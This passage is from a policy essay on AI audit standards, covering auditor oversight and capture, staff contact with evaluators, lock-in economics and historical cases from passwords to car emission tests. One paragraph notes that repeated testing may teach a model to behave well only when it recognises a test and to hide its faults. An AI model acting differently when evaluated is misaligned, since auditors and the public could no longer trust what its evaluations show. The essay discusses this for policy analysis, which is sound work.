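The PCAOB-style overseer that Brundage and colleagues propose could check whether auditors had enough evidence for their conclusions, which readers of a redacted report can't do. The main objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates or the politicians who control it. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, the Big Four firm whose results improved most. Nothing shows that either influenced those results, but Kramer points out that neither body has said whether its official stayed out of decisions about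 EY.

A body overseeing AI audits would face the same risk of capture, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for developers or auditors. Fixed terms, a guaranteed budget and a public count of findings removed after objections would make capture harder, or at least easier to notice.

Accreditation would determine who may audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers with endorsements for specialities, and would let auditors combine their expertise through subcontracting or consortia. Experts are scarce, however, and rules on independence would make the shortage worse. If 30 of 200 qualified people moved between developers and auditors each year, a two-year cooling-off period would keep 60 of them, or 30%, out of the work they know best. A narrower rule could bar people only from auditing their former employer.

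Some of the strongest calls for qualification rules come from firms that would benefit from them. Desai, who wants minimum qualifications and disclosure of conflicts, runs a company that sells AI audits. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also by an auditor, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. Strict entry rules can keep out competitors and raise fees. But the prices in Gujarat suggest that undercutting is a real danger. Auditors there already had to meet formal qualifications, so rules on who may audit would do little without checks on their work.

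The proposal closest to the Gujarat system is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Under this proposal, a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, and developers that opted in would pay a fee to support the system.

The usual objection to such a fund is its cost. If each of six developers had one yearly AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, the fund would need at least $6 million a year, plus the cost of back-checks and staff. The largest developers could afford this, but an equal fee could exclude small ones, so the clearinghouse could base fees on revenue. The opt-in is a bigger weakness, because a developer that expects a bad report can stay out. A law that requires audits could solve this by making payment into the fund compulsory. Federal control would expose the clearinghouse to the kind of political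 pressure the PCAOB has faced.

### Who may talk to the evaluator

These proposals would help little if a developer's staff were afraid to speak to the auditor. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press article, gives both sides of the dispute.

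OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had blamed the way he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job and OpenAI hadn't explained what he did wrong. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside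 safety monitors in.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A developer has good reasons to control some information, such as details that would help someone steal a model, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while talking to a legitimate evaluator. But whatever the reason for these dismissals, staff will probably say less if they don't know which conversations could get them fired.

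An audit standard could reduce uncertainty about what staff may tell the auditor by settling the rules before the audit starts. The developer would list the few kinds of information that need special handling and name a secure way to share them with the auditor. Staff could discuss everything else with the auditor without a manager present. Sarbanes-Oxley already makes it illegal for a listed company's executives to coerce or mislead its financial auditor. An AI standard could also require the developer to tell the auditor if it disciplines anyone over contact with the audit team. The auditor could then hear the employee's account and report any effect on the evidence.

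## The argument that early standards entrench weak practice

Auditors can't apply rules on independence, access or testing until somebody writes them down. Critics of early standards worry that people who write them now will do lasting damage, because the field still knows so little. BSA, the software association, raised a version of this worry about SB 813 in California. The full argument has four premises:

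1. Standards written now reflect immature methods.
2. Once companies and governments adopt a standard, it attracts investment, legal citations and people with an interest in defending it.
3. These make replacement slow, even when better methods exist.
4. A weak standard in force is worse than none, or than a better one that comes later.

The argument depends on all of these claims. If companies could replace a weak standard within a year, for example, a poor first edition wouldn't matter much. If a weak standard still prevented some harm, the public might be better off with it than with nothing, even if it lasted for decades.

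### Lock-in, capture, delay and publicity

Lock-in occurs when parties keep using a standard despite a better alternative because each would lose more by switching than by staying. But an old standard can survive for other reasons. In 2031, for instance, auditors might still test models with 300 requests in plain English, long after attackers have moved on to other methods.

When a weak test stays in use, the cause is lock-in if a better test exists and most people would prefer it, but auditors have trained on the old one, customers' contracts name it, and no developer wants to be the only one with an unfamiliar certificate. The cause is capture if developers control the committee and keep the old test because they can pass it. A captured committee can write a weak standard on its first day, before anyone has invested in it. If the committee is just slow, users have no better standard to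 move to yet, and they will move once one comes out. Some developers may want a certificate only for publicity, and they would switch to any other test that impressed customers as much.

These causes need different remedies. Paying auditors to retrain, for example, would weaken lock-in, but a captured committee would still refuse to change the test. The causes can also reinforce one another, because a developer that has invested heavily in the old test has a reason to seek control of the committee.

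Much of the criticism of AI standards concerns problems other than lock-in. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) calls the creation of auditing standards "actively harmful", mainly because static standards go out of date and there are too many inconsistent ones. It also predicts capture, and audits that do more for a company's reputation than for safety. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and describes organisations that can't decide which to follow.

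Having too many standards can lead to lock-in, in which one standard drives out the rest, even though the two situations are almost opposites. Companies facing dozens of options will probably look at what others have chosen, so a small early lead can grow.

### How quickly tests go out of date

The evidence for the first premise is strong, at least for tests of dangerous abilities. UK AISI built a simulated corporate network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The Decoder reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network. UK AISI later reported that a newer version did so in six of ten attempts and beat the institute's other network in three of ten. By December two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest network to date. Nobody was defending these networks, so the results don't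 show how the models would do against an alert security team.

A standard that used the small network to separate dangerous models from harmless ones would have worked in March. Within a few months, it would have classified leading models from both Anthropic and OpenAI as dangerous, and auditors could no longer have used the test to determine which of them needed the strictest safeguards.

The institute also had to revise its own estimates quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The newest models then improved faster than even the revised trend, though the institute couldn't tell whether this was a one-time jump. If a committee starts work when models can handle tasks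 that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every 4.7 months, models will be able to handle 14-hour tasks after 18 months, which is about how long ISO's quickest procedure takes to produce a standard.

AI products also change in kind. Manheim and colleagues point out that within about a year ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and generate images. An audit standard written for the original text-only product would not have covered most of these changes. Earlier audits also did not test what happened when outside programmers linked several copies of a model to carry out long plans.

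The objection to this premise is that much of an audit standard doesn't depend on what models can do. An auditor in 2030 will still need to know which version of a model customers use, who approved it and who paid for the audit. The rule that 300 tests without a failure support a failure rate under 1% will still hold, under the same assumptions. Drafters can write these parts now with little risk that the text will be outdated in two years.

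Waiting may not help with the other parts either. If capabilities keep changing at this speed, test methods will keep changing too, and a standard written in 2029 will go out of date as fast as one written today. The institute built harder networks as models beat the old ones, and it could do so because no law or contract tied it to a particular test. The first premise is therefore true of specific tests and thresholds, but these do lasting damage only if auditors can't replace them.

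### Why users stay with an inferior standard

The economic theory behind the second and third premises draws heavily on the history of the typewriter. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces today's keyboard to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who patented a writing machine in the 1860s. Its typebars jammed when struck in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce jamming. Later machines could avoid the problem altogether, and some had a more sensible keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY and makers of rival machines were beginning to offer it.

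David gives three reasons why the keyboard layout persisted. First, an employer got more out of a typewriter if typists already knew its keyboard, and a typist got more out of learning a keyboard if many offices had it. Second, this meant that each new user made the whole system cheaper for the others. Third, typists who had learned to touch-type couldn't easily learn a different layout. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could leave for another job. David calls the story "simply illustrative" and doesn't claim to know how common such cases are.

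An audit standard could spread in a similar way. Auditors would learn to collect the evidence it requires, developers would set up their records to produce that evidence, and customers would learn to read the reports. Each group would find the standard more useful because the others had adopted it.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) uses a mathematical model to show how chance can decide which of two technologies wins. The model might apply to audits as follows. Half of all developers prefer a short test before release, and the other half prefer monitoring throughout the year. Developers choose one at a time, in random order, and keep the method they choose. Each gets a payoff of 10 from its favourite method or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of the method it picks.

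At first, every developer picks the method it prefers. Once one method is more than 20 adopters ahead, its popularity outweighs the difference of 2 in preference, and everyone picks it from then on. Until that point, the lead changes like a running tally of coin tosses, which takes about 440 tosses on average to get that far from zero. If each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to a method's value instead of 0.1, a lead of five is enough, and that takes only 25 choices on average. There are far fewer frontier developers than that, so chance alone is unlikely to lock them in unless popularity matters a great deal, but a law that favours one method could lock them in at once.

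Small subsidies can't reverse the outcome. If the winning method is 60 adopters ahead, a developer who prefers the rival method would give up 6 units of benefit to gain 2 by choosing it. The developer would therefore need a subsidy worth more than 4 units, and that amount grows with every new adopter. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, also concludes that the winner isn't necessarily the more efficient technology. Foresight can worsen the problem, because people may adopt the method they expect to win.

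A weakness of the second premise is that many standards never become established enough to lock anyone in. Manheim and colleagues complain that developers ignore much of what already exists, and the European Commission refused to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 even though companies already held certificates. The premise is more plausible for a standard that a law cites or that several large developers adopt at the same time.

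### Ten developers and two standards

As an invented example, suppose ten developers all use a weak audit standard. Each gains 2 from it and would gain 5 from a strong one. Each also gains 1 for every other developer on the same standard, because auditors can reuse their tools and customers can compare the reports. Switching reduces a developer's gain by 2. A developer that stays with the others gets 11, and one that switches alone gets 3. All ten can therefore remain on the weak standard, even though each would get 12 if they switched together.

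| Developers that have switched | Payoff for each one that switched | Payoff for each one that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 11 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 11 | 2 |
| 10 | 12 | – |

All ten developers would be better off if they switched together, because each would get 12 instead of 11. But a developer that switches alone gets only 3, and even a group of nine would just break even. If a developer thinks that either all the others will follow or none will, switching risks losing 8 to gain 1, so it must be about 89% sure that they'll follow before switching makes sense.

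Once five developers have switched, each of the rest gains by following. The first five are harder to move because they are worse off until others join them. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, call the resulting reluctance to switch "excess inertia". When users can only move gradually, the early ones bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs of incompatibility. The opposite error, "excess momentum", can occur because users may move to a new standard without considering those they leave behind. In the example, the last developer on the weak standard gets a payoff of 2.

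Farrell and Saloner had argued in a 1985 paper that identical companies with full information don't get stuck with a worse standard. If the ten developers decide one after another, the last will switch once the other nine have. The ninth knows this, so it will switch too, and the same reasoning applies to each developer back to the first. Inertia appears when companies aren't sure what the others want. In this example, a meeting where all ten developers committed to a date could therefore solve the problem.

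The result also depends on how much developers gain from using the same standard. If each of the other users adds only 0.1, staying is worth 2.9 and switching alone is worth 3, so a developer is better off switching even if no one else does. The benefit of sharing a standard may be small for AI developers, whose products don't have to work together.

Legal recognition can still keep developers on the weak standard. If the law in the original example presumed that users of the weak standard were complying, and that presumption were worth 2 to each of them, staying would be worth 13 and a joint switch only 12. The ten developers would then refuse to switch, even if they could all do so on the same day, until the authorities recognised the strong standard as well.

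A more basic problem is that the example assumes developers want the strong standard. Typists had no reason to prefer a slow keyboard, but a developer may well prefer a weak audit because it's cheap and unlikely to find anything embarrassing. Suppose extra work and awkward findings reduce the gain from the strong standard from 5 to 1. If all ten developers switch, each gets 8, compared with 11 under the weak standard. Even if switching were free, each would get only 10.

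Coordination alone would then achieve nothing, because the developers would agree to keep the weak standard. If the strong standard spared the public harm worth 50, society would still gain from the switch, since the ten developers would lose only 30 in total. The obstacle here is a conflict of interest between developers and the public rather than lock-in. Legislators would have to require the strong standard or make developers pay for the harm.

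### How often harmful lock-in happens

The theory's main critics, Liebowitz and Margolis, accept that the past affects the present, but argue in *Path Dependence* (1998) that most examples of this are harmless or unavoidable. A factory may keep an old machine because a new one would cost more than it saved, or a buyer may regret a choice that was sensible given what anyone knew at the time. They count a case as a market failure only if people passed up a better option that somebody could have known about and that was worth its full cost, including the cost of organising the change.

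Liebowitz and Margolis consider lock-in to an inferior standard rare. David had cited US Navy experiments in which August Dvorak's rival to the QWERTY keyboard repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found that Dvorak himself had supervised the study as a Navy officer, and that the study favoured his design. Other studies showed little or no advantage for his keyboard. They also note that Sony's Betamax video recorder had a two-year head start, but buyers quickly moved to VHS once it offered longer recordings.

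Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that whoever spots a bad lock-in can usually profit by ending it. They examine a table from Arthur in which technology A pays the first user 10 and technology B pays only 4. B improves faster, overtakes A after 30 adopters, and pays 34 against A's 20 after 100. If users look only at the next payoff, they all choose A. But buyers who expect a large market might choose B from the start, and a company that owned B could subsidise the first few buyers and earn the money back later.

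An audit firm could similarly guarantee to cover the losses of any of the ten developers that switched if the rest didn't follow. If the developers believed the guarantee, all of them would switch, and the firm would never have to pay.

David continued the dispute about the facts with a reply, *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). In a fuller answer, he also argued that it is hard to judge whether history did economic harm, because that means comparing what happened with "alternative dynamic paths" that nobody can observe. This is a fair point, but it weakens confident claims on either side. Anyone who says that early AI standards will lock in weak practice also has to say what would have happened without them.

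The critics' reassurance is weaker for audits than for keyboards. Typists and employers would have received most of the benefit of a faster keyboard, so a seller could have charged them for it. Much of the benefit of a strong audit goes to people who never buy one, such as the patients of a hospital that avoids a cyberattack, and a seller can't easily charge them for it.

Liebowitz and Margolis limit their claim to markets. They are less confident that law avoids the problem, because legislators and judges build on earlier law and nobody profits from selling a better statute. They cite one reassuring study, by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein, on how American states adopted laws for limited liability companies. The states tended towards uniform provisions, but the first version of a provision wasn't especially likely to become the common one. Being first may therefore not be enough to make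 Illinois's audit law the national model.

### Replacing an audit method

Another objection to the third premise is that an audit method is far easier to replace than hardware. A railway has to dig up its tracks to change their width, but an auditor can download a new set of test requests in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that rely on this flexibility. The overall process would be standard, but auditors could choose their own methods, measures and criteria and adjust the scope when they found something unexpected.

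David's account of typewriters is a reason for caution. The hardware was easier to change than the typists' skills, which kept the keyboard layout in place. Audit methods also depend mostly on skills and working arrangements rather than equipment. Changing a method would require auditors to retrain and accreditation bodies to find new ways to examine them, and developers might have to renegotiate contracts that specify what an auditor may see. Customers and regulators would also lose some ability to compare new results with earlier ones.

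How far this argument applies depends on what has to change. Replacing the 300 requests with 300 harder ones affects almost nobody except the developers who fail. But if a standard were built on tests of the finished model and auditors later decided that they also had to watch the training, they would need different access and different skills, and would probably charge a different price. A developer that had agreed to a two-week visit might resist a permanent presence, even if experts agreed it was necessary.

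The objection therefore holds for tests but mostly fails for the arrangements around them. Tests go out of date fastest, but they are also the easiest part to replace. The greater danger is that an early standard sets narrow access or a narrow scope, and that contracts, training and laws then come to depend on that choice.

### Whether a weak standard is worse than none

People who rely on a weak standard may take more risks. Suppose ten hospitals use an uncertified model, and each has a 2% chance of a serious incident in a year. A weak certificate leads the developer to fix some faults, which halves the risk to 1%, but another 90 hospitals adopt the model because it is certified. The expected number of incidents rises from 0.2 to 1 a year, although the model is safer. The extra hospitals also benefit from using the model, so the increase alone doesn't prove that the certificate was a mistake.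 It would be a mistake if the hospitals had taken a narrow test for a general guarantee.

Manheim and colleagues describe other ways a poor audit could do harm. If a standard sets a maximum level of risk and compliance is expensive, developers have an incentive to get as close to the maximum as they can. Staff who repeatedly run a model through the same simple tests and correct each failure may also teach it to behave well only when it recognises a test. And if auditors let a developer quietly repair each fault they find, nobody outside learns that the developer had built an unsafe system. It isn't clear how often any of this would happen, but an audit that taught a model to hide its faults would be worse than no audit.

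A weak standard can do some good and still be the wrong choice if it delays a better one. Suppose a weak standard would prevent 20 incidents a year and a strong one 60, and the strong one could be ready in two years if nobody adopted anything in the meantime. Over ten years, waiting would prevent 480 incidents. Adopting the weak standard now would prevent more than that only if the strong one replaced it in less than three years, a delay of less than one year. If the replacement took five years, the total would fall to 400.

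That comparison assumes that a strong standard would arrive if everyone waited. The most important objection to the fourth premise is that, without a common standard, each company's own policies become the default. Brundage and colleagues note that companies in other industries have a mixed record of checking their own work. Auditors in Illinois will mostly apply frameworks that developers wrote for themselves, and a common standard would have to be very weak to require less than those do.

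Company policies can become entrenched too. Developers train staff to follow them and build software around them. If each developer spends the next few years working under its own framework, a later committee will have to persuade each to give up the one it knows.

The fourth premise is therefore most convincing when a weak standard shields developers from lawsuits or when outsiders read its certificate as proof of safety. It is much less convincing when a standard requires developers to keep records, identify each version of a model and disclose what the auditor was not allowed to see. Such a standard does little to protect a careless developer, and the records it requires would help anyone who later tries to write a better standard.

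## Historical tests of the lock-in argument

Several older standards stayed in force for years after people knew what was wrong with them. That fits the argument that early AI standards could become locked in, but capture or simple delay could also explain it. To tell these explanations apart, it helps to know when critics found the weakness, when a replacement arrived and who gained from the wait.

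### The interim audit standards

When the PCAOB took over supervision of American auditors in 2003, it needed standards immediately. That April it adopted the profession's existing standards on an "interim" basis and said it would decide later whether to keep, change or repeal them. It replaced many of them in the following years. But the standards on an auditor's basic duties, such as independence and professional care, stayed in force largely unchanged until the board adopted AS 1000 in May 2024, according to the PCAOB's *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024).

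The delay probably did less harm than its length suggests, because the board reaffirmed the old principles, merged four documents into one and removed outdated wording. A more substantive related change cut the time auditors have to complete their file on an audit from 45 days to 14, which leaves less time to alter the file improperly. Audit software had made a shorter deadline practical well before 2024. The board needed only its own vote and the SEC's approval to make these changes, so low priority seems a more likely cause of the delay than lock-in.

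Switching costs matter more for the interim rules on quality control, which govern how an audit firm supervises its own work. Under the PCAOB's *Quality Control Standards*, firms follow the text that existed on 16 April 2003. The board adopted a replacement, QC 1000, in May 2024 and gave firms until December 2025 to build new systems. It then postponed the deadline to 15 December 2026, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *PCAOB postpones effective date of QC 1000 and related standards* (2025). The interim rules will have lasted more than 23 years by then.

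### Old editions in workplace law

In 1970 Congress gave the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) two years to adopt existing consensus standards without the usual rulemaking. OSHA quickly acquired a large body of rules, many of which cited standards from the 1960s. The standards bodies kept revising their texts, but OSHA's rules still cited the old editions.

In November 2004, OSHA announced a general effort to update its rules' references to consensus standards, according to ISHN's *OSHA publishes final rule on consensus standards*. The next year, OSHA (2005) deleted five outdated references from rules on subjects such as sawmills and arc welding. OSHA (2013) added ANSI's current standards for warning signs but kept the references to the 1967 and 1968 editions, so employers can follow either.

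Rulemaking procedure kept the old editions in the regulations. A federal agency can cite only a specific edition, so every update takes a new rulemaking, and an agency with limited staff will usually put new hazards first. In *Incorporation by Reference* (2011), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on such procedures, proposed ways to keep these regulations up to date and make the cited texts available to the public. According to ACUS, the White House budget office drew on the recommendation when it revised its guidance on standards in 2016. But the part it borrowed concerns public access, and agencies still have to update each citation themselves.

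OSHA reduced the harm by generally not penalising employers who follow a newer edition that protects workers at least as well. Employers could therefore adopt the newer edition without losing anything, so this isn't lock-in in the strict sense. The citation mainly protected employers who preferred the weaker rule, because they could still comply by following a text from the 1960s.

### Password rules

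In 2003, Bill Burr of NIST wrote an appendix that recommended making passwords from a mixture of letters, numbers and special characters and changing them every 90 days (Reilly, 2017, *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*). Companies around the world turned this advice into rules.

The rules worked badly because people comply with them in predictable ways. Someone who has to change "Summer2003!" will probably pick "Summer2004!" or "Autumn2003!". In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested this on old university accounts. If they knew an earlier password, they could guess a later one within five tries for about 17% of accounts. Expiry also does little against a thief who acts quickly. A password stolen on a random day of a 90-day cycle works for another 45 days on average.

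British government guidance gave different advice in 2015, and NIST's 2017 rewrite largely followed it, according to the security blog Bentham's Gaze. NIST dropped the advice on regular changes and found no evidence that requiring special characters was worthwhile, Fortune (2017) reported. Burr told the Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret." The 2017 text said that systems "should not" impose such rules, and the next revision changed this to "shall not". Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), "should not" discourages a practice and "shall not" permits no deviation.

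The old password rules outlived NIST's support for them, partly because auditors check them. The 2022 version of the payment-card industry's security standard still requires passwords with both letters and numbers. It also requires a change every 90 days where a password is the only protection, unless the company continuously analyses the risk to its accounts. In a software vendor's guide, *NIST password guidelines*, Vicente (2026) still warns that audit and security teams enforcing 90-day changes are out of step with NIST's guidance. It is unclear how many companies enforce such changes.

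Password expiry is the clearest case of lock-in so far. Better advice is free, and most employees would welcome it. But a company that drops expiry may have to justify the change to every customer whose contract or questionnaire asks for it. If a breach follows, the manager who removed the rule will probably get the blame.

The rule was also easy to verify. An auditor can look up the expiry setting in a minute, and any two auditors will agree on whether it is 90 days. That made the rule attractive for checklists, even though auditors learned little from it about whether an attacker could get in. A test of 300 harmful requests could remain in AI audits for the same reason.

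### The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book. It sorted systems into classes from D, the lowest, to A1. Each class combined a list of security features with a level of proof that they worked. *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013), a practitioner's retrospective, calls these packages well thought out but suited to few other kinds of product.

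The higher classes required mandatory controls, under which the system uses labels such as "secret" to decide who may read a file, whatever the file's owner wants. The military needed this, but most businesses didn't. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes evaluation as time-consuming and costly for vendors. Lipner had led a project at the computer maker Digital to build a system for the top class. The company cancelled the project in 1990 because too few customers wanted the system.

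The Orange Book had trouble locking anyone in. A 1987 government policy called for at least class C2 protection on shared federal computers by 1992, but commercial buyers were free to ignore it. Attendees at a security conference in December 2000 held a mock wake for the book. Rothke notes in *The Orange Book Is Dead, Long Live the Common Criteria* that some would call it lifeless from the start.

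The Orange Book's successor, the Common Criteria, became an ISO standard in 1999. It separated what a product should do from how thoroughly it is checked, which the Orange Book had packaged together. A vendor or buyer first states the requirements, and an evaluator then checks the product against them at one of seven assurance levels. The new scheme could cover almost any product, but it also let vendors choose claims that were easy to meet.

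Windows 2000 received a certificate at the fourth level in October 2002. The certificate was accurate, but its requirements assumed well-managed users who weren't hostile and would make only casual attempts to break in. It didn't cover the attackers most customers had to worry about. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP.

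Evaluation was also slow. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that a fourth-level evaluation could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take up to two years, by which time the vendor might be selling a newer version. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* points to a deeper problem, that one party often pays for protection while another bears the risk of failure. A vendor who needs a certificate to sell to a government has reason to buy the cheapest one that qualifies.

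In 2014 the countries that accept one another's certificates stopped recognising most evaluations above the second level, unless the evaluations followed requirements written jointly for that type of product. The change came 15 years after the scheme became an ISO standard. It addressed the relevance of evaluations by giving vendors less choice.

Old assumptions can survive even when the documents change. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces most security certification standards in the payments industry to a 1970 Defense Department report, which was mainly about protecting classified information on shared computers. Payment terminals present a different problem, because the shop that holds the terminal may be the attacker.

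### Furniture and flame retardants

California's Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117) took effect in 1975. It required the foam inside upholstered furniture to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds, and manufacturers treated most foam with flame retardants to pass, according to Chemical Insights (2022). A typical sofa contained two or three pounds of chemicals that can cause cancer and reproductive problems, KQED reported. California was the only state with such a rule, but manufacturers sold much the same furniture everywhere, so its test became the national standard in practice.

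The test's main weakness was that it treated the parts of a sofa separately. The state's Bureau of Household Goods and Services describes individual tests of the filling and the cover fabric, with the main emphasis on the filling. In a real fire the fabric usually burns first, and the flame that reaches the foam is much larger than the one in the test. Fire experiments in the 1980s already suggested that the treated foam made little difference.

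The rule still lasted another three decades. The largest makers of flame retardants funded a campaign group that opposed changes, and several bills failed in the state legislature. In 2012 the Chicago Tribune published an investigation into the chemicals. Governor Jerry Brown, who had also been governor in 1975, then demanded a revision, according to Home Furnishing Business' *Flash Points*. The new standard, TB 117-2013, replaced the open-flame test with a smouldering test that furniture can pass without the chemicals. Manufacturers could use it from January 2014 and had to comply a year later (Franken, 2014).

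Most of the delay looks like regulatory capture by the chemical companies, which stood to lose a market that the rule had created. Furniture makers had little reason to defend the old test, since they would have saved money on chemicals without it. Once the governor wanted a new test, the state finished it in less than two years.

The Vinyl Institute, a trade association, objects in *How is California lowering furniture fire safety* that the replacement test no longer covers open flames. Its industry has an interest in the question, but candles and lighters do start fires. *The Feasibility, Benefits and Costs of Adopting TB117-2013* (2016), a staff analysis from the federal product-safety regulator, CPSC, attributes about 390 deaths a year to fires that began in upholstered furniture. A better open-flame test could prevent some of these deaths. The old test, TB 117, is still the best evidence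 here that a weak standard can be worse than none, because it apparently prevented few deaths and it put toxic chemicals in millions of homes.

TB 117 also shows that one state's rule can affect the whole country. A frontier developer is unlikely to build a separate model for Illinois, so an audit method that Illinois accepts could become the national norm without any decision by Congress.

### The European car test

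Until 2017 the EU measured the fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions of new cars on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A car ran for about 20 minutes on rollers in a laboratory, with gentle acceleration. The core of the cycle dated from 1970. *From Laboratory to Road* (2014), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, points out that the cycle's designers never meant it to measure average fuel use or carbon dioxide. Carmakers could also lower their results with tricks such as starting the test with a fully charged battery, so that the engine had less work to do.

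The tricks became more valuable as governments based car taxes on test results and the EU limited each manufacturer's average emissions. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), using data on about 1.3 million cars, found that emissions on the road were about 8% above the official figure in 2001 and 39% above it in 2017.

The official average emissions of new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017, a drop of 30%. With the gap between test and road emissions added, the average fell from about 184 grams to 165, a drop of only 10%. The policy therefore still had some value despite the weak test, but about two-thirds of the official reduction didn't happen on the road.

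EU lawmakers knew of the problem by 2009, when they told the Commission to propose a test that better reflected real emissions. The new test, the WLTP, applied to new car types from September 2017 and to nearly all new cars a year later. Negotiating a worldwide procedure took up part of those eight years. But existing limits and taxes also depended on the old figures, and carmakers benefited from a test that made compliance cheaper. For a time, the EU had to convert the new results into equivalent figures for the old test so that it could apply limits it had already set.

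The replacement worked at first. Early ICCT data put the gap at about 14% for 2018 cars tested under the WLTP. This is close to what we would expect, because the new test gives results about 21% higher than the old one. A car with an old rating of 100 grams that really emitted 140 would get a new rating of about 121, leaving a gap of about 16%.

ICCT (2015) had warned, however, that the new test could also contain loopholes, and called for checks on randomly chosen production cars. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more than their official figures, based on data from fuel meters in the cars. The better test narrowed the gap, but carmakers still have the same reason to optimise for the test.

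### Two quicker repairs

Shops and payment companies that handle card data must follow a security standard from the PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card companies founded. For years the standard accepted SSL, a protocol for encrypting data sent over the internet, and early versions of its successor, TLS. A better version of TLS had existed since 2006. In October 2014, researchers at Google published an attack called POODLE that could decrypt data protected by the last version of SSL.

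Within six months, in April 2015, the council published a new edition of its standard that gave companies until June 2016 to stop using SSL and early TLS. After feedback from the industry, it postponed the deadline to June 2018 (PCI Security Standards Council, 2015). Its general manager, Stephen Orfei, said dropping the old protocols was technically simple but "a lot of business issues surfaced", according to Professional Security's *PCI DSS deadline back to 2018*. A shop can update its server in an afternoon, but customers with old software may then be unable to pay.

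During the extra two years, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* barred new systems from relying on the old encryption and required companies with existing systems to have a formal plan to reduce the risk and switch. These rules kept the old encryption from spreading while companies were removing it. The whole process took less than four years from the POODLE attack, but the extension left some card data poorly protected for two years longer than the council first intended.

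American fuel-economy labels are another example of a fairly quick repair. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had based them on two laboratory tests from the 1970s. By 1984 it knew that the tests overstated fuel economy, and it started to scale the results down by fixed percentages. In 2005 Congress told the agency to update its methods. The EPA finished the rule in December 2006, and labels on 2008 models used a new method with five tests, which also covered fast driving, air conditioning and cold weather. The replacement took less than three years, although recognition of the problem had been slow.

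The EPA still used the old tests to check whether carmakers met fuel-economy limits, because a 1975 law requires it to keep that year's procedures for passenger cars or use others that give comparable results. ICCT (2017), a comparison of four countries' car tests, therefore gives two sets of American figures, one for consumers and one for regulation.

The EPA could change the label test by regulation, but Congress had fixed the compliance test in law. The agency, the cars and the fault were the same, so the comparison is about as close to an experiment on legal citation as a historical case can be. It is imperfect because the industry also had more reason to defend the compliance test, which survived. A stricter label test might have embarrassed a carmaker, while a stricter compliance test could have led to fines.

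### What the repaired standards had

| Standard | Weakness known by | Replacement | What held it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB interim standards (2003) | No serious fault in most | AS 1000 in 2024, QC 1000 due in December 2026 | Low priority, then firms' preparation costs |
| Old editions in OSHA rules (1970s) | Publication of each newer edition | Piecemeal, with some old editions still valid | A rulemaking for each update |
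| NIST password advice (2003) | 2010 | 2017, but it survives in some audits | Contracts, checklists and fear of blame |
| Orange Book (1983) | About 1990 | Common Criteria, 1999 | Government purchasing |
| TB 117 (1975) | 1980s | 2014–2015 | Chemical industry lobbying |
| European car test (1970) | 2009 | 2017–2018 | Limits and taxes based on it, carmakers' interests |
| Early encryption for card payments | 2014 | 2018 | Old software and equipment |
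| US fuel-economy labels (1970s) | 1984 | 2008 models | Little pressure to change until 2005 |

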